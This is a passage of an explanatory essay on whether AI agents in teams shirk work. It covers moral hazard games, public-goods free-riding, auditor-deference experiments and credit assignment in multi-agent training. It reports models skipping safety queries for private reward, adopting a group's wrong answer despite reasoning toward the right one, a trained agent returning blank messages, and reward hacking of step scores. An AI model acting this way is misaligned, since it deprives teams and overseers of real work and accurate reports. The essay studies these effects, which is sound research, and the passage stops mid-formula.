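The certain harm and the request for a safety check are the most likely explanations, but the scripted version introduced both at once, so its results can't separate their effects. Malenfant also warns that the visible justifications don't reveal what caused a decision. Fable doesn't follow a fixed rule of putting safety first, because in the full game its querying depends on what the team stands to gain. Its query rate rose from 0% to 64% when Malenfant raised the team reward from 0 to 1 and kept the price of a query at 0.10.

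### Refusing to pay and failing to answer

At a price of 0.40, Muse and Sol both had query rates below 5%, but they behaved differently. Sol had switched to the easy question, while Muse earned no local reward and produced a complete output only 3% of the time. The program that scores the game counts an unreadable action as a decision not to query, so the drop in Muse's query rate reflects both a response to the price and a failure to produce readable output. An overseer who tracked only the query rate would miss this difference and conclude that both models had stopped paying for information.

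Another reason Nemotron's decline is hard to interpret is that its query rate varied between runs under the same conditions. Malenfant ran it four times under the standard conditions, as part of different comparisons, and the rate was 28%, 37%, 39% and 44%. The drop from 49% to 24% over the whole range of prices is therefore suggestive at best. Nemotron clearly responded to the price in the scripted version, where it gave readable answers 99.5% of the time.

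The smaller models show how many different problems can lie behind a single aggregate outcome. Before any training on the game, the teams on the last three models in this table never succeeded:

| Model | Queried | Earned local reward | Received a correct warning and chose correctly | Complete outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4B | 2.3% | 67.4% | 0.2% | 100% |
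| Gemma-2-2B | 77.8% | 14.8% | 9.2% | 60.4% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 6.8% | 12.1% | 0.1% | 7.4% |

Mistral NeMo could hardly play because it rarely produced a complete output. Gemma-2-2B queried for the information most of the time, but its partner seldom both received a correct warning and made a correct choice. Only Gemma 4B seems to have shirked, since its outputs were all complete, it took the local reward two times in three, and it almost never queried. But the scripted version checked only the five larger models' understanding of their payoffs, and Gemma 4B may not have understood its own. Even an agent that understood its payoffs might decline to query because it doubted its partner.

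Eleven of the fourteen open-weight models succeeded less often than a program that picked valid actions at random, which succeeded about 12% of the time. In the main version of the game, the most valuable option is always the unsafe one, but no agent is told this. A model that sensibly picks the most valuable option therefore fails every time unless it is warned, while a random player sometimes picks the right option by luck. A below-chance score in this game is therefore not evidence that a model deliberately let its partner down.

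OpenThinker3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small reasoning models, mostly produced incomplete outputs. When Malenfant raised their token limit to 32,768, far more of their outputs were complete, but their teams still never succeeded. The token shortage therefore explained the incomplete outputs but not the teams' failures.

### Public goods and contracts

Economists have long studied a simpler game about shared credit, the public-goods game. Each player decides how much of a private endowment to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot and divides it equally, whoever paid in. If player i starts with e and contributes cᵢ, the payoff in a group of N is:

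πᵢ = (e − cᵢ) + r(c₁ + … + c_N)/N

When the multiplier r is between 1 and N, the group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player does best by contributing nothing.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of one model play fifteen rounds with an endowment of 20 points and a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, every agent also chose between two groups, one of which let its members spend extra points to reward or punish one another. If all seven agents join the same group, each contributed point returns about 0.23 points to its contributor and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Each agent then gets 32 points from the pot if everyone contributes everything, or keeps its 20 if nobody contributes.

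Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 points on average, slightly more than people did in the experiment the design came from. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), contributed 5.4. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted any contribution of 5 points or less as free-riding. By that measure, o1-mini free-rode 69% of the time, and the four models without reasoning training never did. In a typical explanation, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

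The results for o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, only partly fit the paper's title, which suggests that reasoning itself is to blame. The model ran at three levels of reasoning, and its average contribution rose with the level, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 points. It free-rode 7% of the time at the low level, never at the medium level and 30% of the time at the high level, which had only a single run. The models with and without reasoning training also differ in many other ways, such as their developers and training data, so the comparison can't isolate reasoning as the cause. All of the models date from early 2025 or before, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

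*The AI agent's dilemma* (Malenfant, Kirshner, Pan and Wu, 2025) had language models play an employer and a worker. The employer chose among contracts based on enforceable incentives, trust or a bonus, and the worker then chose how much costly effort to make. The models favoured enforceable incentives over trust, and more deliberation brought their behaviour closer to what economic theory predicts. This fits the public-goods results for o1-mini and Sol's switch in the scripted game. A model that calculates carefully may cooperate less if it considers only its own payoff.

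### The payoffs were in the prompt

Both Malenfant and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told the agents in their games how their actions would affect their payoffs. A model that then picks the action with the higher payoff may just be following what it takes to be its instructions. That choice wouldn't show that the model skips checks when nobody has mentioned a payoff.

This objection applies most strongly to Malenfant's scripted version. Malenfant describes the private payoff as the agent's assigned objective and reports that Muse often justified a query by saying that safety took priority over the instruction to follow that payoff. On this reading, Sol and Nemotron were obedient, and Fable disobeyed to protect another agent's case. An overseer could presumably get Sol to query more by telling it to maximise the team's payoff instead. Earlier work gives this some support. According to Malenfant,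 Phelps and Russell (2025) gave GPT models cooperative, altruistic, competitive or selfish roles in simple economic games, and the models' donations and cooperation changed to match.

The objection is weaker against the public-goods experiment, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left any goal out of the prompt. The prompt gave the agents the rules and the payoffs. o1-mini pursued its own payoff without being told to, while Llama contributed nearly everything under the same rules, so obedience alone can't explain the difference.

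Recall from training might explain why some models free-ride. The public-goods game appears in many textbooks, along with the conclusion that a rational player contributes nothing. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, argue that tests with directly visible rewards may elicit behaviour that models retrieve from their training data. Free-riding agents referred to game-theoretic equilibrium in their explanations far more often than cooperative agents did, which fits this suspicion. However, when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold the game as a story for Llama and o1-mini, the contrast between the two models largely remained. A model that relied on recall would have had to recognise the game in its new form.

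Gupta and colleagues don't tell agents the payoffs. In their simulation, agents share a renewable resource, such as a fishery, and have to work out how their actions translate into gains from what happens to them and their neighbours. The models still differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation, so such differences don't depend on a payoff table in the prompt. But this is poor evidence about shirking, because effort in that game means harvesting, which enriches the agent and depletes the common stock. An agent that makes less effort is therefore helping the others.

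These games also differ from real work because the agents give up only part of their score. Choosing to query takes hardly more computing than choosing the easy question, and contributing 20 points takes no more than contributing none. A reviewing agent that runs a program to check it, however, uses extra tokens and time.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study effort that has a real cost. In their model, an agent privately decides which language model to use for a job and how many tokens to spend on it, and the employer pays the agent a share of the value of the result. The agent switches to a different model once its share passes a threshold. Sreenivas and Larson set the costs and quality levels using open-weight models' results on benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. They then simulated both sides with bandit algorithms, simple learning programs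 that try out options and repeat the ones that pay, and these settled close to the predicted strategies. This suggests what a firm might learn to do if it were paid by results and nobody could see its token budget. The language models were the tools that the agent chose between, so the study did not test their own willingness to work.

At most, these experiments support the conclusion that some capable models will leave out work the team needs when the prompt gives them a private cost and a small share of the benefit, even though they understand what the team loses. The cleanest evidence comes from one author's game, played by five models.

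Ordinary prompts seldom contain a payoff table, but an overseer might do something similar by telling each agent that it will be ranked on speed or on how few tokens it uses, without mentioning how the team's result counts. Sol's and Nemotron's scripted results are a reason to expect fewer checks under such a prompt. An experimenter could test whether agents also skip checks without that line by leaving out payoffs and varying only the work involved, so that the same check takes one tool call in some runs and twenty in others.

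## Does belonging to a group make an agent work less?

People work less in groups even when nobody shows them a payoff table. In 1979, the psychologists Latané, Williams and Harkins asked students to clap and shout as loudly as they could, alone and in groups, and found that each student made less noise in a group. Part of the loss could have come from poor coordination, with people shouting at different moments. To rule this out, the experimenters blindfolded the students, played noise through headphones, and had each one shout alone while believing others were shouting too. Students who thought they were in a group of six still shouted about 74% as loudly as when they knew they were alone. The psychologists called this drop in effort social loafing.

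In 1981, the same three researchers reported that loafing disappeared when people believed the experimenters could measure each person's noise separately. Karau and Williams pooled 78 studies in a 1993 meta-analysis and found loafing across many tasks and populations. It was weaker when someone could evaluate each person's work, and also when people expected their colleagues to do badly. An overseer who sees only a human team's result should therefore expect some loafing.

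Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up the habit of working less in a group. But Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, decline to apply such categories to their agents, because the categories rest on social mechanisms that the agents don't share. A convincing test on AI agents must measure each agent's own effort and change only the group's size, as the 1979 experiment did with people.

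### Auditors who agree on a wrong answer

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, claim to have found loafing in language models. They gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a puzzle that involves finding an ID in a computer's log by following three linked facts, separated by random log entries. The prompt opens with a wrong ID, presented as an unverified guess. Text from one of three benchmarks surrounds the puzzle: GAIA (tasks for general assistants), SWE-bench (software problems) or Multi-Challenge (long conversations). They scored only the puzzle, so their results don't measure ability on those benchmarks.

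In some runs the model worked without colleagues. In others, Shehata and Li told it that one, two, three or five named AI auditors, who didn't exist, would evaluate its answer and correct any errors. When there were two or more auditors, Shehata and Li added that they had all already agreed on the wrong ID. With 25 line-ups of auditors, 100 items from each benchmark and three models, this came to 22,500 runs.

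| Correct answers with... | No auditors | One auditor, no stated view | Two auditors, agreed on the wrong ID | Five auditors, agreed on the wrong ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA text | 100% | 96% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench text | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge text | 98% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA text | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench text | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
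| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge text | 87% | 83% | 59% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA or SWE-bench text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge text | 52% | 51% | 50% | 51% |

Shehata and Li count a run as loafing when the model adopts the wrong ID. Claude almost never did, regardless of the number of auditors. It failed half of the Multi-Challenge runs, but it failed just as many without auditors. The other two models adopted the wrong ID in at most 2% of runs without auditors, even though those prompts also included it. The claim that others had agreed on the ID therefore led these two models to adopt it.

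That looks more like deference than loafing. A single auditor with no stated view changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and text. The experiment didn't test three or five auditors with no stated view, so group size never changed on its own. Accuracy also mostly recovered between two auditors and five, whereas loafing should get worse as a group grows. The mix of auditors changed as well, which weakens this evidence. With SWE-bench text, GPT-5.4 was right 31% of the time when the list put a GPT auditor before a Claude auditor, and 21% of the time when it put Claude first. An agent that was only saving effort would have no obvious reason to respond to the order of the names.

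Shehata and Li also report a gap between the models' reasoning and their answers. A second model, from a different company and without access to the number of auditors, graded the reasoning from 1 (cites none of the three facts) to 5 (cites all three). Shehata and Li calculated the gap by dividing this grade by five and subtracting the share of correct answers. For GPT-5.4 with SWE-bench text and two auditors, the gap is 0.68 − 0.23 = 0.45. They conclude that the model often worked out the right ID and then reported the wrong one to please the group.

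If they are right, the model did all the work, which is the opposite of loafing. But the measure is rough, because reasoning that cites no facts still scores 0.2, and a model can cite all three facts without drawing the right conclusion. With GAIA text and no auditors, GPT-5.4 averaged a grade of only 1.07 while getting every answer right. Shehata and Li accept that this grade reflects how much reasoning the model writes out, not how much it does.

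These results may still hide some saved effort. GPT-5.4's average grade with SWE-bench text fell from 4.94 without auditors to 3.40 with two, which means it cited fewer of the facts it needed. It may have been saving effort, or just relying on the auditors. Reasoning length would be a more direct sign of effort, but none of the study's six measures counts tokens.

The most likely case of loafing is the one exception among the nine combinations. With Multi-Challenge text, a single auditor with no stated view cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 98% to 25%. The model adopted the wrong ID in only 7% of those runs, so in most of its failures it gave neither answer. It may have left the puzzle to the auditor, but the same auditor had almost no effect with the other two kinds of text. The model may instead have replied to the long conversation surrounding it.

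### Telling agents that responsibility is shared

The bystander effect in Shehata and Li's title comes from a 1968 experiment by Darley and Latané, in which people were slower and less likely to help in an emergency when they believed others were present. The usual explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each bystander feels less responsible and expects somebody else to act. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) repeats the experiment with language models playing the people. Its results show what a model has learned about bystanders, but they don't show how carefully the model checks a delivery note.

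*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested the explanation on six agents that handled the steps of a supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving the goods at a shop. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. Each agent completed its step and filed a report in which it could flag an anomaly. Arslan paired every defective case with an otherwise identical case without the defect, so that false alarms could be subtracted from correct ones.

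Arslan changed one paragraph of the agents' instructions between conditions. It made flagging anomalies either a duty that each agent held individually and couldn't delegate, or a duty that all the agents shared. A control version applied the same individual or collective language to documentation instead. Arslan also varied whether one, three or six companies owned the six steps. All the combinations and repetitions took 345,600 requests for each of two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

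Before collecting the data, Arslan registered a prediction that shared responsibility would do more damage as the group grew. The paper calls this growth with chain length, but every chain had six steps and only the number of companies varied. The prediction failed, with an estimated effect of 1.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini (95% confidence interval −3.1 to 5.2) and −1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (−4.1 to 1.5). Any effect of the number of companies is therefore probably small in this set-up, while the effect of a longer chain remains untested. The agents couldn't look up the layout of the chain and never saw one another's reports, so they may have had little indication of how many others were involved.

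The wording itself seemed to matter, although Arslan hadn't planned to test this. Agents with individual responsibility were better at telling defective cases from clean ones, by 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 5.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For GPT-4.1 mini, the advantage was almost the same with one, three and six companies (3.8, 3.6 and 4.0 points).

This is weak support for diffusion of responsibility. Arslan used three versions of each paragraph, and the most emphatic one told the agent that the duty was "yours alone". For GPT-4.1 mini, the advantage was 9.3 points with that version but only 0.8 and 1.4 with the two milder ones, neither distinguishable from zero. The milder versions led it to flag more defects but also to raise more false alarms, so it didn't get better at spotting faults. Claude Haiku 4.5's advantage held with all three versions, at 9.6, 5.2 and 2.8 points. In the documentation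 control, however, collective language did better than individual language by nearly five points on both models, and it isn't clear why.

Arslan acknowledges that the experiment can't separate motivation from sophisticated instruction-following. An agent told that a duty belongs to it alone may take this as a request to flag more. Flagging also takes almost no extra effort, since the agent files a report either way.

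The main outcome can also hide idle agents. Arslan counted a case as flagged if any of the six agents flagged it, so one alert agent could make up for five that did nothing. Arslan concedes that this masked effects on individual agents.

An agent that reports no defects may also be unable to find them. When Arslan tested seven other inexpensive models, three of them flagged nothing in 300 attempts on defective cases, and wrote coherent reports along the lines of "No irregularities found". The defects were probably too hard for them, since Arslan had set the difficulty to suit the two main models, but an overseer reading those reports might well suspect that the agents hadn't looked.

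### Up to ten agents in the moral hazard game

The agents in Arslan's experiment had no payoffs to consider. Malenfant varied group size in the moral hazard game, where an agent gives up part of its own reward to uncover a hazard in a colleague's case. Groups of more than two agents form a ring, and each agent can query only the next agent's case. At every group size, a query reduced the agent's reward by 0.10, and the team earned its reward only if every agent made the correct final choice.

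| | Query rate with 2 agents | 3 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents | Team success with 2 agents | Team success with 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 100% | 68.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 14.7% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 47.8% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 17.6% | 17.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 36.7% | 45.9% | 41.3% | 43.8% | 15.6% | 0% |

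As the group grew, Opus took the local reward instead of querying, and its outputs were all complete. This looks like a clear case of social loafing, but the payoffs give Opus a reason to do this apart from any psychological effect of belonging to a group.

Under the game's payoffs, querying is worthwhile for an agent in a pair only if its partner is more than 90% likely to query too. In a larger group, the chance that all its colleagues query has to be above 90%. With nine colleagues who decide independently, each has to query more than 98.8% of the time, because 0.988⁹ is about 0.9. If each queried at the 90% rate that Opus showed in pairs, all nine would do so only 39% of the time. An agent that cared only about its own payoff would then stop querying, even though the price and the reward were the same as in a pair.

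At the rate Opus reached with ten agents, an extra query doesn't help the team. It costs 0.45 and gains the team at most 0.15, the next agent's reward for a correct final choice, because the chance that all nine colleagues query is practically zero. An agent that skips the query therefore isn't shirking. All ten agents would still be better off if they all queried, so they have a coordination problem, much like the one that group penalties create.

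Repeating the experiment with scripted colleagues who always query could separate the two explanations. With equal shares, querying would then leave the agent 0.05 better off in a group of any size, so a query rate that fell as the group grew would be evidence that group size itself reduces querying.

An overseer who saw only the team's results could also make the opposite error and accuse Sol or Nemotron of loafing. Each Sol agent queried almost as often in a group of ten as in a pair, yet the team's success rate fell from 100% to 69%. Malenfant points out that ten independent agents that are each right 96% of the time would all be right in 66.5% of games, so the requirement that every agent succeed accounts for nearly the whole drop. Nemotron's teams went from occasional success to none, while its query rate showed no clear trend.

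Muse almost never took the local reward, and the share of its outputs that were complete fell from 44% with two agents to 13% with ten. Much of its decline therefore seems to have happened because it became less able to play the game as the group grew.

### Less from each agent without less effort

Loafing research goes back to Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that the more people pulled together, the less each one contributed. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, find a similar curve among language models that answer the same question and then debate it. Their explanation is that the agents' answers become alike, so that another agent adds little new evidence. They convert N agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

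N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how closely the agents' answers agree, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). When ρ is 0.5, thirty agents are worth fewer than two independent ones, no matter how hard each one works.

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. On difficult arithmetic word problems, thirty agents that read one another's answers produced about as much variety as 1.8 independent agents. When they revised their answers without seeing anyone else's answer to the problem, the figure was about six. Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated these figures from the spread of the final answers, not directly from the formula. The debating agents didn't get worse individually. On these problems, they changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse at every team size. The team lost variety because its members copied one another, which can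 happen without any of them trying less.

An agent in a large team may also do less because the overseer has given it fewer tokens. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with several kinds of team on the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and teams that combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents took 44.3. Dividing the budget by these averages gives about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 110 for the team. Total turns grew faster than the number of agents, so the average agent took more turns in a larger team but had fewer tokens for each.

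The agents appear to work harder if effort is measured in turns but less if it is measured in tokens, and the shared budget explains both results. That budget was only an average. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the earlier study describes no enforced limit on each run, so individual runs may have used more.

More tokens don't necessarily mean more work either. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), teams that organised themselves used more tokens as they grew (a rank correlation of 0.40 with team size), but they didn't finish correspondingly faster (−0.07). The agents used the extra tokens to message each other, occasionally with encouragement, and to keep the work consistent.

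*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, treats a fall in tokens per agent as a gain in efficiency. By that measure, a team whose reviewers stopped reviewing would look more efficient. Counting specific checks, such as how often a reviewer runs the program, would be more informative, as long as the job requires the same checks at every team size.

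## What does training on a team score teach the agents?

Even when a developer gives every agent full credit for the team's result, the score doesn't show which of an agent's actions helped, because other agents cause many of the changes in the score. Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a shared reward.

### How colleagues' errors hide an agent's own effect

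Suppose an agent gets its step right 80% of the time without a check and 90% of the time with one, and checking has no downside for it. Each of its teammates independently gets its own step right 90% of the time. The agent has to learn from the team's score alone that checking is better.

Write d for the difference in average score between the two behaviours, and V₁ and V₂ for the variance of the score under each. After m runs of each behaviour, the measured difference has a standard error of √((V₁ + V₂)/m). For d to be twice that error, the number of runs has to be:

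m = 4(V₁ + V₂)/d²

If the score counts correct steps, d is 0.1 in a team of any size, but every colleague adds 0.09 to both variances. A team of n agents then needs 100 + 72(n − 1) runs of each behaviour, so the requirement grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. It grows faster if the score is a pass that requires every step to be right:

| Agents | Runs of each behaviour if the score counts correct steps | Runs of each behaviour if every step must be right |
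|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 244 | 260 |
| 10 | 748 | 1,180 |
| 30 | 2,188 | 13,900 |

In the pass-or-fail version, the check matters only when all the colleagues succeed. With thirty agents, it raises the pass rate by less than half a percentage point. (The other agents can vary their behaviour in the same runs, so the totals don't multiply by thirty again.)

Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns only from a global reward needs a number of examples that grows roughly linearly with the number of agents. They also describe algorithms that learn from local reward signals, for which the number grows only with the logarithm of the team's size. An overseer who sees only the team's result can't use these algorithms, because it has no local signals to give the agents.

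Long runs probably cause the same problem as large teams. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026, argues that a single final reward becomes less informative about any one decision as the number of decisions grows. The argument is informal and gives no rate for this decline. In one example, a critic agent's single warning turns a 1,500-step run from failure to success. If every message gets equal credit, training reinforces that warning no more than the routine messages around it.

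### Lazy agents before language models

Researchers knew how this noise affects agents well before anyone trained teams of language models. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), Sunehag, Lever and colleagues described a "lazy agent" problem, in which training on a joint reward leaves an agent contributing little or nothing. They attributed it to partial observability, meaning each agent sees only part of the situation. They also found that an agent can receive spurious rewards for events it neither caused nor saw.

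An agent can learn this kind of laziness even when effort itself carries no penalty. Suppose one of two agents becomes competent first. When the second agent experiments, it tends to get in the first one's way and lower the team's score, so training teaches it to stay out of the way.

Their remedy was to give each agent its own estimate of future reward, Qᵢ, based on what it observes (oᵢ) and what it does (aᵢ), and to require the estimates to add up to the team's:

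Q = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + … + Q_N(o_N, a_N)

Training compares only the sum of the agents' estimates with the team's reward, and passes the correction back through the sum to each estimate. As *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) explains, an agent gets credit according to how well its own observation and action predict the team's reward. Each agent can also choose its action alone, because the actions that maximise the separate estimates also maximise the sum. Sunehag and colleagues report better results across a range of tasks, particularly when they combined the method with shared weights, information about roles and communication channels.

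A sum fits poorly when every agent has to succeed. Suppose two agents earn a reward of 1 only if both make a check. If each checks in half the runs, the best-fitting sum predicts 0.75 when both check, 0.25 when one does and −0.25 when neither does. All three predictions are wrong, but they still favour checking, because each agent's check adds 0.5. If the other agent checks in only one run in ten, an agent's own check adds just 0.1 to the prediction, which is harder to detect through the noise. So each agent may fail to learn to check because the other hasn't learned to yet.

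### A reasoning agent that returned blanks

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found lazy agents in ReMA, an earlier system that pairs two language-model agents to solve mathematics problems. A planning agent breaks the problem down and monitors progress, a reasoning agent does the calculations, and the two take turns. Both use the same model weights and differ only in their instructions. Training scores the final answer, compares that score with those of other attempts at the same problem, and applies the result to every turn of the attempt.

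In one problem, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. After training, the planning agent noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, and calculated 2,520 itself. The reasoning agent returned a blank. The planning agent declared the work finished, and the reasoning agent then submitted 2,520 as the answer. A reasoning agent that counted the letters could have found the right answer, 1,260.

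Zhang and colleagues measured how much an agent contributes by blocking the model's attention to everything the agent had written in one step and measuring how far the model's predictions for the next step changed. A small change means the step had little influence. In the untrained pair, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planning agent's grew.

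Zhang and colleagues also instructed the planning agent not to work out the final answer and the reasoning agent never to return an empty or trivial response. The gap in influence narrowed, but the reasoning agent remained less influential than it had been before training. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the untrained pair scored 75.0%, the trained pair 74.4% and the trained pair with the new instructions 75.6%. These differences of three and six problems could be due to chance, so the influence measurements are better evidence of a change.

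Influence doesn't measure usefulness, though. A reasoning agent may barely change what comes next when it confirms a correct plan after checking it, but may change a great deal when it makes a confusing mistake. Because the two agents share their weights, a low influence figure could also mean that one model has learned to do the whole job in its planning role. The blank messages are harder to excuse because they contain no work.

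### Why training favoured the blanks

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that ReMA's training formula divides each turn's contribution to the update by the number of turns in the run. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run both end in a correct answer, each turn counts for 1/2 in the short run and 1/4 in the long one, so training reinforces the short run's behaviour more strongly. Runs with blank or copied messages did have fewer turns during the first twenty training steps.

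Dividing by the number of turns probably doesn't explain on its own why the blanks spread. Zhang and colleagues write that the short run is also penalised less when both runs fail, but their formula gives its turns a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/4, so training penalises them more. Because training scores each run relative to other attempts at the same problem, the extra reward and the extra penalty would roughly cancel if short and long runs were correct equally often.

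Their remedy drops the division and adds two rewards. One goes to steps with more influence on the next step, averaged over similar steps from other runs to steady the estimate. The other is for restarts, in which the reasoning agent throws away its earlier work and begins again. A restart earns a reward if discarding that work makes a correct final answer more likely, or a wrong one less likely. Zhang and colleagues tested the result on seven mathematics benchmarks, using three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

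| Average score, by number of parameters | Untrained pair | Pair trained with ReMA | Pair trained with the remedy | One agent trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.6 | 42.6 | 48.1 | 45.7 |
| 7 billion | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 55.1 |
| 14 billion | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 | 58.1 |

ReMA's training improved the pair on average, but a single trained agent did better at every size. An overseer who compared the pair only with its untrained version would have seen progress and missed that the second agent was adding nothing.

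Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the remedy one at a time and reported results on four of the benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model. The full version averages 50.0. The average drops to 47.2 without restarts, to 45.0 if the formula still divides by the number of turns, and to 43.6 without the influence reward. A single agent averages 46.2, so the pair needs both the corrected formula and the influence reward to beat it.

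The gains are less certain than their reported precision implies. One of these benchmarks has 30 questions, so a single answer changes its score by 3.3 points. The remedy also included extra fine-tuning on restart examples created with GPT-4o's help, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

Instead of measuring how far an agent changes the next message, a developer can measure how far it changes the result. A difference reward compares the team's score with the score it would have had without the agent:

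Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without i)

Here z stands for everything the agents did in the run, and G is the team's score. Suppose three reviewing agents search a program for faults, and the score is the number of different faults they find between them:

| Agent | Faults found | Shared reward | Team's score without the agent | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | B and C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
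| 3 | None | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Under the shared reward, agent 3 finds nothing but gets as much reinforcement as each of the other two. The difference reward gives it zero. It also gives no agent credit for fault B, because agent 1 or agent 2 alone would have found it. The difference rewards therefore add up to 2 rather than 3, which is harmless in training.

An agent can't change the score that the team would have had without it, so anything that raises its difference reward raises the team's score by the same amount. Subtracting that score also removes the noise from other agents' independent contributions. If the team's score counts correct steps, an agent's difference reward depends only on its own step, so the 100 runs that a lone agent needs are also enough in a team of thirty.

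A difference reward helps much less when every step has to be right. If the coder's error makes the run fail, the run would still have failed without the reviewer, so the reviewer gets a difference reward of zero whether or not it worked carefully.

To calculate an agent's difference reward, the developer needs the score the team would have got without that agent. For the list of faults, the developer can recount without the agent's entries. But if the other agents read its messages and acted on them, the developer has to rerun the rest of the job without it, and repeat this for each agent. The developer also has to decide what "without" means, because removing the agent, blanking its messages and substituting a weaker agent can all lead to different scores.

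Counterfactual baselines avoid removing the agent. As the survey describes them, they hold the colleagues' actions fixed and compare the result with what the agent's usual mix of actions would have produced. Write Q for the expected team score, a for the agent's action, and p(a′) for the probability that it would have chosen a′:

Advantage of a = Q(a, others) − Σ p(a′) Q(a′, others)

Suppose the reviewer runs the program in a quarter of its reviews. Given what the researcher and coder have done, the expected score is 0.9 if it runs the program and 0.5 if it doesn't. The baseline is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, so running the program earns the reviewer +0.3 and skipping it earns −0.1. If the researcher's notes are so bad that the expected score is 0.2 either way, the baseline is also 0.2. Both choices then earn zero, and the reviewer isn't penalized for the notes.

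This takes no reruns, but it requires a critic, a second model that learns to predict the team's score for combinations of actions, including ones nobody took. Errors in the critic's predictions cause errors in the credit each agent receives. The calculation also needs a probability and a predicted score for every alternative action, which is feasible for an agent with two choices but not for one that could write any message.

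### What current methods do for language-model teams

An agent could have sent any of endlessly many messages, so a method called C3 samples a few substitutes for the one it sent and estimates how each would have turned out. The survey notes that the computation required grows at least in proportion to the number of messages times the number of samples. Eight substitutes for each of 1,500 messages would mean 12,000 estimates for one run. Of the 84 works the survey retained, only C3 estimates the counterfactual effect of individual messages.

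Other methods work at a coarser level. Dr. MAS adjusts the reward statistics separately for each agent, because training becomes unstable when developers apply the usual single-agent method to a team. SHARP gives each agent credit based on its Shapley value, an average of what the agent adds to different possible subteams. Puppeteer trains a critic to judge the decisions of the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work.

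Credit is especially hard to assign for decisions to create a sub-agent. When an orchestrator creates one and the run succeeds, no one can tell from the record whether the orchestrator would have succeeded alone. Combining methods can count the same success twice, for example if C3 rewards a useful message and a critic also rewards the orchestrator for the delegation that led to it. The survey found no published method that divides the team's reward exactly among levels such as delegation and messaging.

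Developers can also reward individual steps directly instead of inferring their value from the team's result. Zhang and colleagues tried this on ReMA, scoring each turn with a model trained to judge steps in mathematical reasoning. Training collapsed after about 30 updates. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking, in which agents learn to get higher scores without getting better at the task, though the collapse alone doesn't prove this.

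Step rewards also create their own incentives. According to the survey, agents rewarded for successful tool calls make redundant ones, and agents write longer messages when a judge scores what they write. An overseer worried about shirking could easily mistake either behavior for diligence.

The clearest industrial example comes from Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. Its Kimi K2.5 has an orchestrator that can create up to 100 sub-agents, and the company trained it with a reward made of three parts:

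r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

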